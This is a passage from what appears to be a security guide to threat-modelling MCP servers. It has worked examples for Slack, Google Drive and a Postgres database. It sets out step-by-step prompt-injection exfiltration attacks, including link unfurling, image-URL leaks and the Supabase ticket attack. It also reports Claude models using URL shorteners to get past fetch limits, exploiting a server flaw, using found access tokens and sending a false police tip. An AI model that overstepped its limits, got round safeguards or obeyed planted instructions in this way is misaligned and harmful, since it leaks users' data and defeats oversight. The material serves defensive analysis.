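Some of the best evidence for misuse without an attacker comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). It describes Claude running commands through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around data restrictions, and using URL shorteners to get past limits in a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

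Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in most of the cases, Claude kept going when it couldn't finish the task as given. When a university's analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in another script on the server, used it to run commands, and finished the calculation. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query data normally available only for a fee.

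Other cases look more like mistakes. In an evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions for those tasks ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

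In an earlier investigation of more serious security incidents, Anthropic identified recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet. A team that runs a practice copy of its help desk should therefore consider what happens if the model treats the real help desk as the copy.

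None of this shows how often such misuse happens. Anthropic reported cases it had found in its own tests and internal use, and they involved websites rather than a typical company's MCP server. But they suggest realistic causes for misuse cases, because many began with an unclear or impossible task. On the help desk, a manager might ask the assistant to clear the repair backlog by Friday when no contractor is free. The model could close the tickets even though the repairs haven't been done. The entry point is the manager's request, the tools are `list_tickets` and `close_ticket`, and the association might notice only when tenants complain that their boilers are still broken.

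*MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, similarly links unintended actions to agents that have more tools than they need, particularly in long-running work. An assistant asked to summarise the backlog can't close tickets if it doesn't have `close_ticket`.

Anthropic had limited the length of the addresses that some of its fetch tools accepted, partly to block injection attacks, and several models used URL shorteners to get around the limit. Even if `read_web_page` accepts only short addresses, its "way out" cell in the matrix should stay filled until someone has tested whether a redirect or a shortener gets around the restriction.

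The police tip shows why the last field of a misuse case needs care. Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, and Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police system had marked the tip as spam, which limited the harm but didn't alert Anthropic.

### Whether the risk belongs to the session

The main objection to analysing one server at a time, made on the Model Context Protocol's own blog, is that risk is "a property of the session", because people routinely combine tools from several servers. How dangerous an email search tool is depends on what else the model can use. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues support this, as eight of their nine cross-server chains leaked data at least once.

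The objection is right about combinations. An analyst could examine a server that only sends text messages, find no private data or untrusted content, and approve it. Connecting it to the same host as the help desk could then complete the trifecta. But the team doesn't need a new threat model for every combination. It can keep a short record of what each server contributes, so ten servers need ten records even though they can form 1,023 combinations.

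Each record needs the three columns of the trifecta and a fourth for harmful changes. A commenter quoted by Model Context Protocol suggested that hosts use similar labels to stop all three capabilities from coming together once the model has read untrusted content. Suppose the housing association has removed the help desk's three ways out:

| Source of tools | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | Harmful changes |
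|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk server | Tenant records and tickets | Tickets and attachments | None | Closes and deletes tickets |
| Text-message server | None | None | Any phone number | Sends messages in the association's name |
| Host's own file tools | Every file the user can open | Downloaded files | None | Overwrites files |

To check a session, the analyst looks for an entry in each of the first three capability columns across everything connected to the host. The help desk and the file tools together still have no way to send data out. The text-message server adds one, so a hostile ticket could lead the model to text a tenant's address to any phone. The server also allows harmful changes, because the same ticket could trigger a false message to every tenant.

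Some risks don't depend on the session. GitHub's server had all three parts of the trifecta by itself, and an overreaching clerk needs only one tool. *MCP-in-SoS* draws the security boundary around the individual server and the resources it can reach, whichever client makes the request.

The records can raise false alarms and miss real connections. They would flag the chain with the music collection, even though it never leaked in ten trials. They can miss a connection through shared storage, where one server writes a file that another reads the following week in a separate conversation. Each record should therefore list the places the server writes to that other tools can read. Someone also has to repeat the check whenever a user connects another server, which users on many hosts can do without asking anyone.

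## Worked example: a chat server

Slack released an official MCP server for its chat service in February 2026. Suppose a project manager at a building company connects it to an AI assistant. Every Monday, the assistant summarizes what happened on four building sites, each of which has its own Slack channel. The tools and permissions in this example come from Slack's documentation of late 2026.

### Mapping the server

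Slack runs both the server and the back end, so messages pass to the company behind the MCP host but not to a separate server operator. Slack reminds users that connecting a client gives it access to their Slack data, and advises them to think carefully before using other MCP servers alongside this one. Some companies also put an intermediary between the host and Slack. Scalekit, for example, connects AI agents to other services and stores and refreshes each user's Slack token, so it would need its own box on the diagram.

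Each user signs in with OAuth, and the server acts with that user's token. Every client needs a registered Slack app with a fixed identity. The app must be internal to the company or published in Slack's marketplace, and administrators can require approval for it. An attacker therefore can't simply register a client, but these checks don't stop prompt injection.

Slack also lets a company reuse an existing app. That app's token may have scopes that none of the MCP tools need, which widens the server's reach.

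Published tool lists for this server differ. Anthropic's *Slack*, the server's entry in Claude's directory, lists 11 tools. Speakeasy's *Slack MCP server* lists 13 and Scalekit lists 19, while Slack's own page adds file uploads and tools for structured lists. Anthropic warns that it can't verify that a developer's tools won't change. The company should request the tool list through its own host and base the threat model on that.

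### What the server can read

| Data | Sensitivity | What the tools can return | Scopes | Who else can write into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public channels | Medium: plans and site problems | Every public channel, joined or not | `search:read.public`, `channels:history` | Any member, bots, and the guests and partner companies in a channel |
| Private channels | High: bids and staff matters | Channels the manager belongs to | `search:read.private`, `groups:history` | Everyone in the channel, and its bots |
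| Direct and group messages | Very high: confidential remarks | The manager's own conversations | `search:read.im`, `search:read.mpim`, `im:history`, `mpim:history` | The other people in each conversation |
| Files | High: contracts and drawings | Files the manager can open | `search:read.files`, `files:read` | Whoever uploads a file, and whoever wrote it |
| Canvases (shared documents) and lists | Medium: schedules and contacts | Those the manager can open | `canvases:read`, `lists:read` | Anyone who can edit them |
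| Profiles | Medium: contact details and roles | Profiles of people in the workspace | `search:read.users`, `users:read`, `users:read.email` | Each person, in their own profile |

All six rows are both private and untrusted. Even a "public" channel is public only within the company.

The summary needs four channels, but a search covers every public channel unless the model sets an option that limits it to channels the manager has joined. Search results also include the surrounding messages by default, so the model may read hostile text that didn't match its search.

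Slack split its search permission into separate scopes for public channels, private channels, direct messages and group messages. Only the public-channel scope is compulsory, so a company could allow public search alone. The tools that read a whole channel or thread use the `history` scopes instead. A token with `groups:history` can be used to read the manager's private channels even without `search:read.private`, so keeping those channels out of reach means withholding both scopes.

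According to Scalekit's copy of the tool definitions, one search tool covers only public channels, but its definition describes its files as those "accessible to the acting user". This leaves it unclear whether the tool returns files from private channels. The analyst can test this by putting a file with a made-up word in a private test channel and using the tool to search for that word.

### Who can write what the model reads

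Anyone who posts in one of the four site channels can put text in front of the model, and some of those people don't work for the company:

- Guests can access only the channels someone has invited them to. Composio's copy of Slack's definitions adds that a single-channel guest gets one channel plus direct messages.
- Partner companies can share a channel through a feature called Slack Connect. According to Slack, every organisation in such a channel can read and send messages, share files and see the channel's history.
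- Bots can post text from elsewhere. If the company's website sends enquiries to a channel, anyone on the internet can write there. Search leaves out bot messages by default, but the model can include them. The tool that reads a whole channel has no such option in Scalekit's list, so the analyst should assume it returns bot messages until a test shows otherwise.

A hostile message can do harm from a channel that the manager doesn't read. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed that an attacker could post text in a public channel with no other members and get Slack's built-in AI to put a key from another user's private channel into a link. If the user clicked the link, the key leaked. Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* reported that Slack at first considered the evidence insufficient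 but later patched the flaw.

### What the server can do

| Action | Who receives the result | Can anyone undo it? | What the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read | The model | Nothing to undo | Search words, channels, dates, whether to include bots |
| Send a message | Everyone in the conversation, and possibly a website through a link preview | Partly: someone can delete it, but people may have read it | The channel or person, the text and any links |
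| Schedule a message | The same people, later | Only before it goes out, if someone notices | The same, plus the time |
| Save a draft | The manager | Yes | The channel and the text |
| Create a conversation | Everyone the model adds, up to 1,000 people for a channel | Partly: invited people may have seen the contents | The name, the members, whether it is private |
| Create a canvas | The manager, and anyone who gains access to it | Partly, if others have read it | The title and text |
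| Update a canvas | Everyone who can open it | Only if an old copy exists | The canvas, and what to add, replace or delete |
| Upload a file | Everyone in the channel, if the model shares it | Partly: someone may have downloaded it | The file, the channel and a message |

The remaining tools add emoji reactions and create or change lists. A changed list could matter if, say, another program orders materials from it.

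Messages go out under the manager's name. Slack's guide to building a sample app describes the app as acting "as and on behalf of the user", and its example code configures the model provider never to ask for approval. That setting is convenient for a demonstration, but developers who copy the code will carry it into their own apps.

Slack rejects a user's message to a channel that the user hasn't joined, according to Slack's *chat.postMessage method*. The model can still post in any of the manager's channels or send someone a direct message. Slack generally allows one message per second to a channel, which would hardly slow a leak, because one message can contain thousands of characters.

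Sending and scheduling both need the `chat:write` scope, so the company can't use scopes to allow one without the other. Slack's table of scopes has no entry for drafts. If the company wants an assistant that drafts messages but can't send them, it has to find out whether drafting works without `chat:write`.

In *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, a post on Slack's developer blog, Kemple calls `chat:write` low-risk and suggests always allowing it. Kemple reserves manual review for scopes that read data, such as `channels:history`. This makes sense for a bot that only posts build notices. But if an assistant already reads private channels, `chat:write` lets it send that data out, which completes the lethal trifecta. A reviewer therefore has to consider the app's read and write scopes together.

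### The link-preview flaw in Anthropic's Slack server

When Anthropic introduced MCP, it published several example servers, including one for Slack. MCP-Universe's *Slack MCP Server* shows that the server's settings included a bot token and a list of channels. A team could restrict the server to a single private channel and reasonably conclude that the assistant could safely post there without approval, since only colleagues would see the messages.

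Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, from a security research blog, showed why this was wrong:

1. An attacker plants text in a document or a source-code file.
2. A user asks the assistant to analyse the file. The text leads the model to collect private information and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's site.
3. The model posts a message with that address to the private channel.
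4. Slack's servers fetch the address to build a preview of the page, which Slack calls "unfurling".
5. The attacker's web server records the request, including the private information in the address.

Slack sent the request to the website without anyone having to click the link. The channel restriction controlled who could read the message, but it had no effect on that request.

The researcher demonstrated the attack twice. In the first test, invisible characters in a source file led Claude Code to take a key from a settings file on the developer's computer. The key did not come from Slack, so it would have leaked even if the Slack token could only post to one channel. In the second test, a user asked Claude Desktop to summarise a document and post the summary for the team. The document's text led the model to copy the latest message from one channel into a link in another.

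The fix is a small change to the server's functions for posting and replying. Slack's posting method has one setting for previews of text pages and another for media such as images. The researcher set both to false in those functions, and the previews stopped. The advisory also suggests an optional list of permitted domains. With previews off, the data would still leak if a colleague clicked the link.

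Anthropic never released the fix. The researcher reported the flaw on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the server two days later. Whether the report prompted this is unclear. The server had more than 14,000 weekly downloads around that time, and the security vendor PolicyLayer says it "remains widely installed". Anyone still running it has to change the code or switch to another server.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-34072 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the published severity scores for it differ widely:

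- The researcher gave it 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high.
- VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* gave it 9.3, which counts as critical, and considers all default deployments affected.
- VulDB's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server unfurling information disclosure* shows 5.3 and calls the flaw "problematic".

The US government's vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025), includes VulnCheck's score but none from NVD itself. A later copy of the record, Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), lists its NVD status as "Deferred".

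VulnCheck's score is so high because VulnCheck assumed that the attack needs no special conditions and no action by a user, and that it can seriously damage the integrity and availability of other systems. In both demonstrations, though, a user first asked the assistant to read a hostile file. The attack only discloses data, although a stolen key could allow further damage. A score of 9.3 may suit an unsupervised agent on a machine with many keys, but it seems too high for an assistant that can read only public announcements.

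### Whether the official server fetches links

The official server may have the same weakness. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* states that Slack previews all links in messages from users and apps by default. The document now advises developers to consider turning off previews for messages that a language model writes. Slack's overview of its own MCP server doesn't mention whether the server follows this advice.

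Scalekit's copy of the message-sending tool has an option that turns on previews from installed apps, such as GitHub or Jira, so those are presumably off unless the model turns them on. The tool has no option for ordinary previews. Slack may have turned them off inside the server or left them at the default. If it left them at the default, the model and the host have no setting to stop them.

Slack lists URL filtering among the safeguards for its own AI features, but that doesn't mean it also filters links posted by an outside assistant. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports the same problem in Telegram, where OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can use through chat apps, was vulnerable with the default settings.

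The company can answer this question using a web server it controls. The tester uses the MCP server to post a link to the web server that contains a made-up word, then checks the web server's log for that word. Looking for a preview in the chat window isn't enough, because Slack's servers fetch a link to check its content type before deciding whether to show a preview. The tester should try both a text page and an image, since Slack treats them differently, and repeat the test with a scheduled message, a draft and a canvas.

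### Three misuse cases

| Field | Private messages leaked | Colleague deceived | Secret found through search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A subcontractor wants to know what its rivals have bid | A fraudster wants the company to pay a false invoice | The manager asks the assistant to correct the company's website but has no editing rights |
| Entry point | A message in a channel the two companies share | The website's enquiry form, which a bot posts to a site channel | The manager's own request |
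| Tools in order | `slack_read_channel`, `slack_search_public_and_private`, `slack_send_message` | `slack_read_channel`, `slack_search_users`, `slack_send_message` | `slack_search_public`, then the host's web browser |
| Data | Bids discussed in a private channel | The name and role of the accounts clerk | A website password that someone posted years ago |
| Harm | The subcontractor learns the rival bids and adjusts its own | The clerk pays the fraudster | The assistant changes the website with an administrator's rights, and the password is now in the conversation |
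| How anyone would notice | The message stays in the shared channel; Slack's audit logs record MCP activity | The clerk phones the manager, or the manager sees the sent message | The website's log shows a login to the administrator's account |

In the first case, the subcontractor's employees read the assistant's message in the shared channel, so the bids leak even if Slack never fetches a link. A guest who planted the text might instead receive the bids in a direct message, which the manager's colleagues wouldn't see.

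Scheduling makes the second case worse, because the attacker could time the message to arrive on a Friday evening, when the manager is hard to reach. The company should send a test message and see whether Slack marks it as coming from an app. If the message looks exactly like one the manager typed, the clerk has little reason to doubt it.

The third case involves no attacker, just as there was none when a Claude model used the property map's access tokens. An employee could find the same password with Slack's ordinary search, but would probably realise it was meant for someone else. An attacker could combine the first and third cases by having the model search for passwords and send them out.

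### The worst plausible misuse

For this company, the leak is probably the worst of the three. The clerk can stop a false payment with a phone call, and the company can change a password, but it can't undo the leak once the subcontractor has read the bids. The same path could also leak staff matters, legal advice or passwords for other systems.

The leak counts as plausible only if each of these facts holds in the company's own deployment:

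- Someone outside the company can write in a channel that the assistant reads. The channel's member list shows this.
- The token can read private channels, through either the search scopes or the `history` scopes.
- The token has `chat:write`, and the manager belongs to a channel that the outsider can read.
- The host sends messages without approval, or the manager tends to approve them without reading them.
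- The model follows planted text of this kind. The company can test this with invented bids in a test workspace, using the same model and host.

If the test with the web server shows that Slack fetches links, the third fact matters less, because the attacker doesn't need to belong to any channel. The assistant could post the link in a private channel or even in the manager's messages to themselves. The author of a PDF that a colleague uploaded could receive the bids without ever having access to the company's Slack.

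## Worked example: a cloud drive server

Google opened its official Drive MCP server to developers as a public preview in May 2026. Suppose the recruiter from the earlier examples connects the server to an AI assistant to compare the 60 applications in the March folder. The drive also contains salary offers and interview notes, and the recruiter shares some folders with outside recruitment agencies.

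### Mapping the server

Like Slack, Google runs both the server and the back end. The recruiter signs in with OAuth, and the server acts with the recruiter's permissions. According to Google, someone first has to create an OAuth client in a Google Cloud project, mark it as belonging to an AI agent, and enter the client's ID and secret in the host. The diagram should show who manages that project.

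A company can instead use a service account with domain-wide delegation, which lets one program impersonate the company's employees. The server could then reach every employee's drive.

Google also requires whoever deploys the server to screen prompts and responses for prompt injection, using either Google's Model Armor service or a documented solution of their own. If Model Armor's logging is on, it records everything it screens, so the log needs a row in the data inventory. Google's example command turns on filters for malicious web addresses and dangerous content but doesn't name one for prompt injection. A team that copies the command should check that a prompt injection filter is running.

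### What the two permissions allow

Google's setup guide specifies two scopes. Google defines `drive.readonly` as permission to see and download all the user's Drive files. The other, `drive.file`, allows an app to see, edit, create and delete only the files the user uses with that app. *Google Drive builtin app verification*, a forum thread about the file-copying program rclone, quotes a fuller definition of `drive.file`: the app can create new files and modify those the user opens with it or selects for it in a file picker.

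The assistant can therefore read everything the recruiter can open but change only a few files. If it misreads "clear out the old applications", it shouldn't be able to delete a CV that an applicant uploaded, because the recruiter never gave the app permission to change that file. It could still delete summaries it wrote.

Google classes `drive.file` as non-sensitive and recommends it. But as with Slack's `chat:write`, a reviewer has to consider it together with the read scope, because `drive.file` lets the assistant write what it has read into a new file.

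### The fifteen tools

Muhammad, in *Google Workspace MCP for AI Agents*, counted 7 Drive tools in Google's documentation after the preview began. The current list has 15, so at least eight are newer than that count:

| Tools | What they do | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| `search_files`, `list_recent_files` | Find files | Nothing to undo |
| `read_file_content`, `download_file_content` | Return a file's contents | Nothing to undo |
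| `get_file_metadata`, `get_file_permissions`, `list_file_revisions` | Return details of a file, who can open it, and its versions | Nothing to undo |
| `list_shared_drives`, `get_shared_drive_metadata` | Return details of shared drives | Nothing to undo |
| `create_file`, `copy_file` | Add a file to the drive | Partly: someone may have read it |
| `update_file`, `upload_file_revision` | Change a file or add a new version | Only if the old version or details survive |
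| `trash_file` | Moves a file to the trash | Yes, until someone empties the trash or Drive clears it |
| `request_access` | Asks for access to a file | No, once the owner has seen the request |

### What "the user's files" includes

The recruiter may think of "my files" as the folders they created. The search terms in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* show that the server covers much more:

| Where the files come from | Example | Who else can write into them |
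|---|---|---|
| The recruiter's own folders | CVs and interview notes | Applicants, through the files they submit |
| Shared drives | Employment contracts | Members with editing rights |
| Files other people have shared with the recruiter | An agency's list of candidates | Anyone who knows the recruiter's email address, unless an administrator blocks outside sharing |
| Files open to the whole company | A colleague's draft budget | Any colleague who opens a file to everyone |
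| Files shared by link | An old project plan | The owner, and anyone whose link allows editing |
| Folders synchronised from a computer | Documents and downloads | Whoever wrote the files saved there |
| The trash | Rejected applications | Whoever could edit the file before its deletion |

All seven rows are both private and untrusted. The synchronised folders are easy to miss because a recruiter who backs up a laptop to Drive may not realise that the assistant can read the backup.

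Old links are harder to assess. GNOME's *Drive API requires updates to your code before Sep 13, 2021* reproduces a Google notice about a change to link sharing. Since that change, an app may need a second identifier, called a resource key, to open a file shared by link. The change did not affect files shared directly with a person. The analyst should therefore try a few old links in a test account before deciding how many belong in the inventory.

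### How a shared document reaches the model

An outsider can share a hostile document with the recruiter and give it a title such as "March warehouse applicants". Its text can enter the conversation without the recruiter opening it, because `search_files` by default returns up to about 5,000 characters of text from each document that matches a search. Ten results could add about 50,000 characters by ten different authors. `get_file_metadata` also returns an extract by default, as Google notes, although its name suggests only details such as the title and date.

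Google annotates `search_files` as a tool that doesn't deal with outside parties. This may be accurate because the search stays within Drive, but the results can include text written by anyone who has shared a file. A host that uses this annotation to decide which results to check for untrusted content would skip these results.

The server can label files that are shared with, owned by or created by someone outside the organisation. Labelling is off by default and misses some text written by outsiders. For example, if a colleague saves an applicant's emailed CV to the drive, Drive records the colleague as the file's creator and owner. The file may then count as internal even though the applicant wrote it.

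### Whether the server alone offers a way out

For each route, the table shows what a prompt injection could do through the tools and what a thief with the token could do with the scopes:

| Route | Do the tools allow it? | Do the two scopes allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Create a file in a folder outsiders can read | Yes, with `create_file` | Probably, but test it |
| Give an outsider access to a file | No listed tool does this, but check `update_file` | Yes, for files the assistant created or the user gave it |
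| Add a comment that sends an email | No listed tool does this | Yes, for the same files |
| Write in an outsider's existing document | `update_file` and `upload_file_revision` can change files | Only if the user gave the assistant that document |
| Ask an outsider for access to a file | Yes, with `request_access` | Test it |

The first route is the most worrying. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* shows that the model chooses both the text of a new file and the folder it goes into. A file in a shared folder normally inherits the folder's permissions, so the agencies could read it immediately. The attacker can also share their own folder with the recruiter and name it in the hostile document's instructions, so they don't need to find an existing shared folder.

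`drive.file` might let the assistant create files in a folder it has never used. Wells (2021), in *Unable to access folder picked by the Google Folder Picker*, reported that an add-on with this kind of access could create a file in a folder it couldn't look up. But that is one old forum post, and the user had picked the folder for the add-on.

The Drive server's only tool devoted to permissions, `get_file_permissions`, lists them but can't change them. Google (2026) announced that the server includes "permissions management", which suggests more, namely that the model can share files. Drive's API does let an app with the `drive.file` scope share and comment on its own files. A thief with the token, or a host that can run code and read the token, could therefore copy private text into a new file and share it with anyone.

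Access requests could leak data too, because Drive normally notifies the file's owner. The analyst should check whether `request_access` takes a message as input, because the model could put a salary offer in it.

Spreadsheets also need a test, because `create_file` converts suitable content to Google's own formats by default and Google Sheets has functions that fetch web addresses. The tester can use the company's own web server to check whether a spreadsheet created this way sends it a request, as with Slack's link previews.

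### When Google's server asks for approval

Google's server can pause a sensitive call and have the host ask the user to confirm it, a process called form elicitation. Google's examples include sharing files, trashing files and accessing shared data, but not creating a file in a shared folder. Whether that action also triggers a confirmation needs to be tested.

The server has two addresses. Google's *MCP Reference* says the main one is intended for hosts that support these confirmations. The other offers only tools that can run without confirmation under the default policy, and returns only items the user can access without confirmation. It might therefore suit the recruiter better, even if the host supports confirmations. The analyst should compare what the two addresses return for the same account.

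On the main address, Google advises users to set the host's prompts for this server to "Always allow", so that they don't have to approve an action twice. That leaves Google's server to determine which calls need approval. The host also supplies the answer to each approval request, and the server can't verify that a person gave it.

### A misuse case with these tools

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | A recruitment agency wants to know what the company is offering candidates |
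| Entry point | A document and an editable folder that the agency shares with the recruiter |
| Tools in order | `search_files`, `read_file_content`, `create_file` |
| Data | Salary offers in the recruiter's private folder |
| Harm | The agency reads the offers and uses them to win candidates for another client |
| How anyone would notice | The new file appears in the agency's folder under the recruiter's name, and Google's audit log may show that an agent created it |

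The company can test this with two accounts, one inside the company and one outside. The inside account holds invented salary offers, and the outside account shares a folder and a document with it. The tester asks the assistant to save a file in the shared folder, notes whether anyone has to approve the save, and checks whether the outside account can open the file. In a second run, the tester has the assistant read the shared document to see whether the model follows the instruction planted in it.

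The same leak can happen by accident. The recruiter might ask the assistant to save a shortlist in "Interviews" when two folders have that name, and the assistant might choose the one shared with an agency. `create_file` identifies a folder by a code, so an approval dialog that shows only the code won't help the recruiter spot the mistake.

### What Google's other servers would add

Google has separate servers for Gmail, Docs, Sheets, Chat and other products, and its example settings connect nine of them. Google lists the scopes each one requests. The Docs server requests permission to edit all the user's Google Docs. That would include an attacker's document if the recruiter has editing rights, which opens a route that `drive.file` had blocked. The Chat server adds permission to post messages, and the Gmail server adds permission to compose emails.

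Data can also link one server to another. A Drive project, which groups related sources, can contain the identifier of a Gmail thread in a form the Gmail tools accept. Someone who can edit the project might use such an identifier to point the model to a particular email.

### A broad Workspace server and a hardened version

Before Google released its own servers, developers had built others for Google's office products, which Google sells together as Workspace. One of the broadest covers 12 services, according to *Google Workspace*, its directory listing, and can change sharing settings. Another developer published a version intended to withstand prompt injection, described in Glama's *Hardened Google Workspace MCP*. It removes the most direct ways of sending data out:

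| Function | Tools in the broad server | Hardened server | What the model might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | `send_gmail_message` | Removed; drafts remain | Write a draft that the user sends without reading closely |
| Change mail filters | `create_gmail_filter`, `delete_gmail_filter` | Removed; listing remains | Nothing through these tools |
| Share files | `share_drive_file`, `batch_share_drive_file` | Removed | Put a new file in a shared folder |
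| Change permissions or owners | `update_drive_permission`, `remove_drive_permission`, `transfer_drive_ownership` | Removed; viewing remains | The same |
| Create files | `create_drive_file` | Kept | The same |
| Update file details | `update_drive_file` | Kept | Possibly move a file into a shared folder |
| Edit documents, spreadsheets and slides | Several | Kept | Write private data into an attacker's document |
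| Edit forms | Several | Kept | Put private data in a form that outsiders can open |
| Manage calendar events | Several | Kept, but can't add attendees | Write in a calendar that outsiders can see |
| Use Chat, Tasks and Search | Several | Removed | Nothing through these tools |

The hardened server's documentation includes a warning about shared folders and attackers' documents. According to the documentation, the server can't tell the user's own documents from an attacker's, and blocking edits to all shared documents would prevent ordinary work.

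Two of the kept tools, `update_drive_file` and `create_drive_file`, need a source code check. Glama's *Update Drive File* describes a tool with the same name, on another community server, that can move files between folders and change sharing settings. If the hardened version can do either, outsiders could gain access to an existing file. The broad server's Drive code, in a copy on Glama, sets a size limit for downloads from web addresses. If `create_drive_file` can fetch a web address, the model could put private data in that address.

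Removing tools by name is also unreliable. Another Workspace server described by Glama combines sharing, changing permissions and transferring ownership in one tool, so a list of the old names wouldn't block it.

The server requests the `gmail.compose` and `gmail.modify` scopes, and Google allows sending email with either. The documentation is wrong to say that the server can't send email because it doesn't request `gmail.send`. The server also requests the full `drive` scope, which allows sharing. The hardening therefore restricts the model but not someone who has the token.

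Google's server is safer than the hardened server in one respect, because `drive.file` covers only selected files. The model can't write in an attacker's document unless the user has given the assistant access to it, whereas the hardened server can write in any document the user can edit. Both may leak data through a new file in a shared folder.

### Zenity's demonstration against ChatGPT

In August 2025, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity demonstrated a leak through ChatGPT's Google Drive connector, a built-in feature that predates Google's MCP server. The attack needed no tool for writing or sharing:

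1. The attacker shared a document with the victim. It contained about 300 words in tiny white text.
2. The victim asked ChatGPT for a summary, and the document entered the conversation.
3. The hidden text led the model to search the victim's Drive for API keys, which programs use to access other services.
4. The model wrote an image link with the keys in its web address.
5. ChatGPT's interface loaded the image, which sent the keys to the attacker.

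The connector supplied the hostile text and the keys, but the data left through the host, which loaded images automatically. OpenAI already checked whether image addresses were safe. The researchers got past the check by using Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, which ChatGPT trusted and whose logs the attacker could read. The attack could send only a limited amount of data at a time, but an API key is short enough to fit. After Zenity reported the problem, OpenAI blocked the technique.

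In January 2026, the security company Radware published a similar attack called ZombieAgent, which OpenAI had fixed in December 2025. OpenAI had previously stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, so Radware's hostile text supplied a ready-made address for each character, and the model spelled out private data by opening those addresses in order. In principle, an attacker could try the same trick with `request_access`, using a different locked file for each character, although dozens of requests would be slow and conspicuous.

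Withholding `drive.file` should prevent the recruiter's assistant from creating files, but it wouldn't stop a leak through an image. The analyst also has to test whether the host loads images or opens links from addresses the model has written.

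## Worked example: a database server

Suppose an online bicycle shop keeps its records in Postgres, a database system, and connects them to an AI assistant through an MCP server that the shop runs itself. A product manager wants to ask the assistant which products get the most complaints per unit sold. Some of the text in the database comes from outside authors, the shop's customers, who fill in profiles, delivery notes and complaint forms.

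The server has two tools. `list_tables` returns the table names, and `execute_sql` runs any query the model writes. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a tool on Snowflake's official server with the same name and function. Because `execute_sql` can run any query, the analyst has to look in the database to find out which records the server can reach.

### Building the data list from the role's grants

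A role is the account a program uses to log in to Postgres, and a grant is a permission attached to a role, such as permission to read one table. The analyst can build the data list in five steps:

1. Find the role in the server's connection settings. Check whether it is a superuser, owns any tables, or belongs to other roles, because it normally inherits their permissions.
2. List its grants on tables and views, including grants that apply to every role. A grant can cover only some columns, so a role might be able to read customers' names but not their phone numbers.
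3. List the functions the role can call.
4. Check which tables have row-level permissions, and whether the role is exempt from them.
5. Log in as the role and count the rows that come back from each table.

An empty result in step 5 doesn't prove that a table is out of reach. Postgres checks grants first and row-level permissions second, according to Snap's *API keys*, a copy of documentation from the database host Supabase. A missing grant produces an error, whereas a row-level rule that matches no rows produces an empty result. If the result is empty, the role already has the grant, and a small change to the rule could expose the rows.

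For the shop, an administrator's role would give this list, with invented numbers:

| Table | Rows | Contents | Who else can write into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `customers` | 80,000 | Names, addresses and phone numbers | Each customer, in their own profile |
| `orders` | 300,000 | Purchases and delivery notes | Each customer, in the delivery note |
| `support_messages` | 120,000 | Complaints and replies | Anyone who opens a ticket |
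| `products` | 200 | Names and prices | Staff only |
| `staff` | 60 | Names and salaries | Staff only |
| `api_keys` | 15 | Keys for payment and delivery services | Administrators only |

The three largest tables hold data that is both private and untrusted. The smallest table may be the most dangerous, because its 15 rows give access to other companies' systems. The product manager needs only totals from `orders` and `support_messages`, with the product names.

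### Row-level permissions and the keys that bypass them

Permission to read the `orders` table normally covers all 300,000 rows. Customers who sign in to the shop's website should see only their own orders, so the shop also needs row-level permissions. Postgres implements these as policies, which are conditions attached to a table, for example that the customer number on an order matches that of the signed-in customer. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that the database tests this condition on each row before it applies the query's own conditions, with a narrow exception for functions that can't leak data. A query for all orders therefore returns only four rows to a customer who has four orders.

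The table's owner has to turn policies on. If the owner turns them on but writes none, the table returns no rows. The owner can also write separate policies for reading and changing data, so that staff can read every ticket but edit only their own replies.

Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always skip the policies. A table's owner skips them too, unless the owner has chosen to be bound by them. If a developer connects the MCP server with the account that created the tables, the policies normally don't limit what the model can read.

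Supabase offers two kinds of key. Requests made with a publishable key run under limited roles, so the policies apply. A secret key uses `service_role`, which has full access to the data and bypasses the policies through its `BYPASSRLS` attribute. Supabase's *API keys* recommends secret keys for back-office programs and warns that a leaked one exposes all of a project's data.

### The Supabase demonstration

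In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated how an AI agent with the `service_role` role could leak private records. The demonstration used a support-ticket system in which three parties had different permissions. According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a customer could only create their own tickets and messages. A support agent could read and answer tickets but couldn't open sensitive tables. A developer worked in the code editor Cursor, whose AI agent connected to the database as `service_role` through Supabase's MCP server.

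The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker, posing as a customer, submitted a ticket through the public form. Its text contained instructions addressed to the AI agent.
2. The developer asked Cursor to show the latest open ticket.
3. The model looked up the database's tables and fetched the ticket's messages, so the attacker's text entered the conversation.
4. The model generated a query that read every row of `integration_tokens`, a private table of access tokens for other services.
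5. The model generated another query that added those rows to the ticket as a new message.
6. The attacker reloaded the ticket page and read the tokens.

The policies worked as intended, since customers are entitled to read replies to their own tickets. But the policies did not apply to the agent that wrote the reply. The agent was a confused deputy, using the developer's authority on behalf of a customer.

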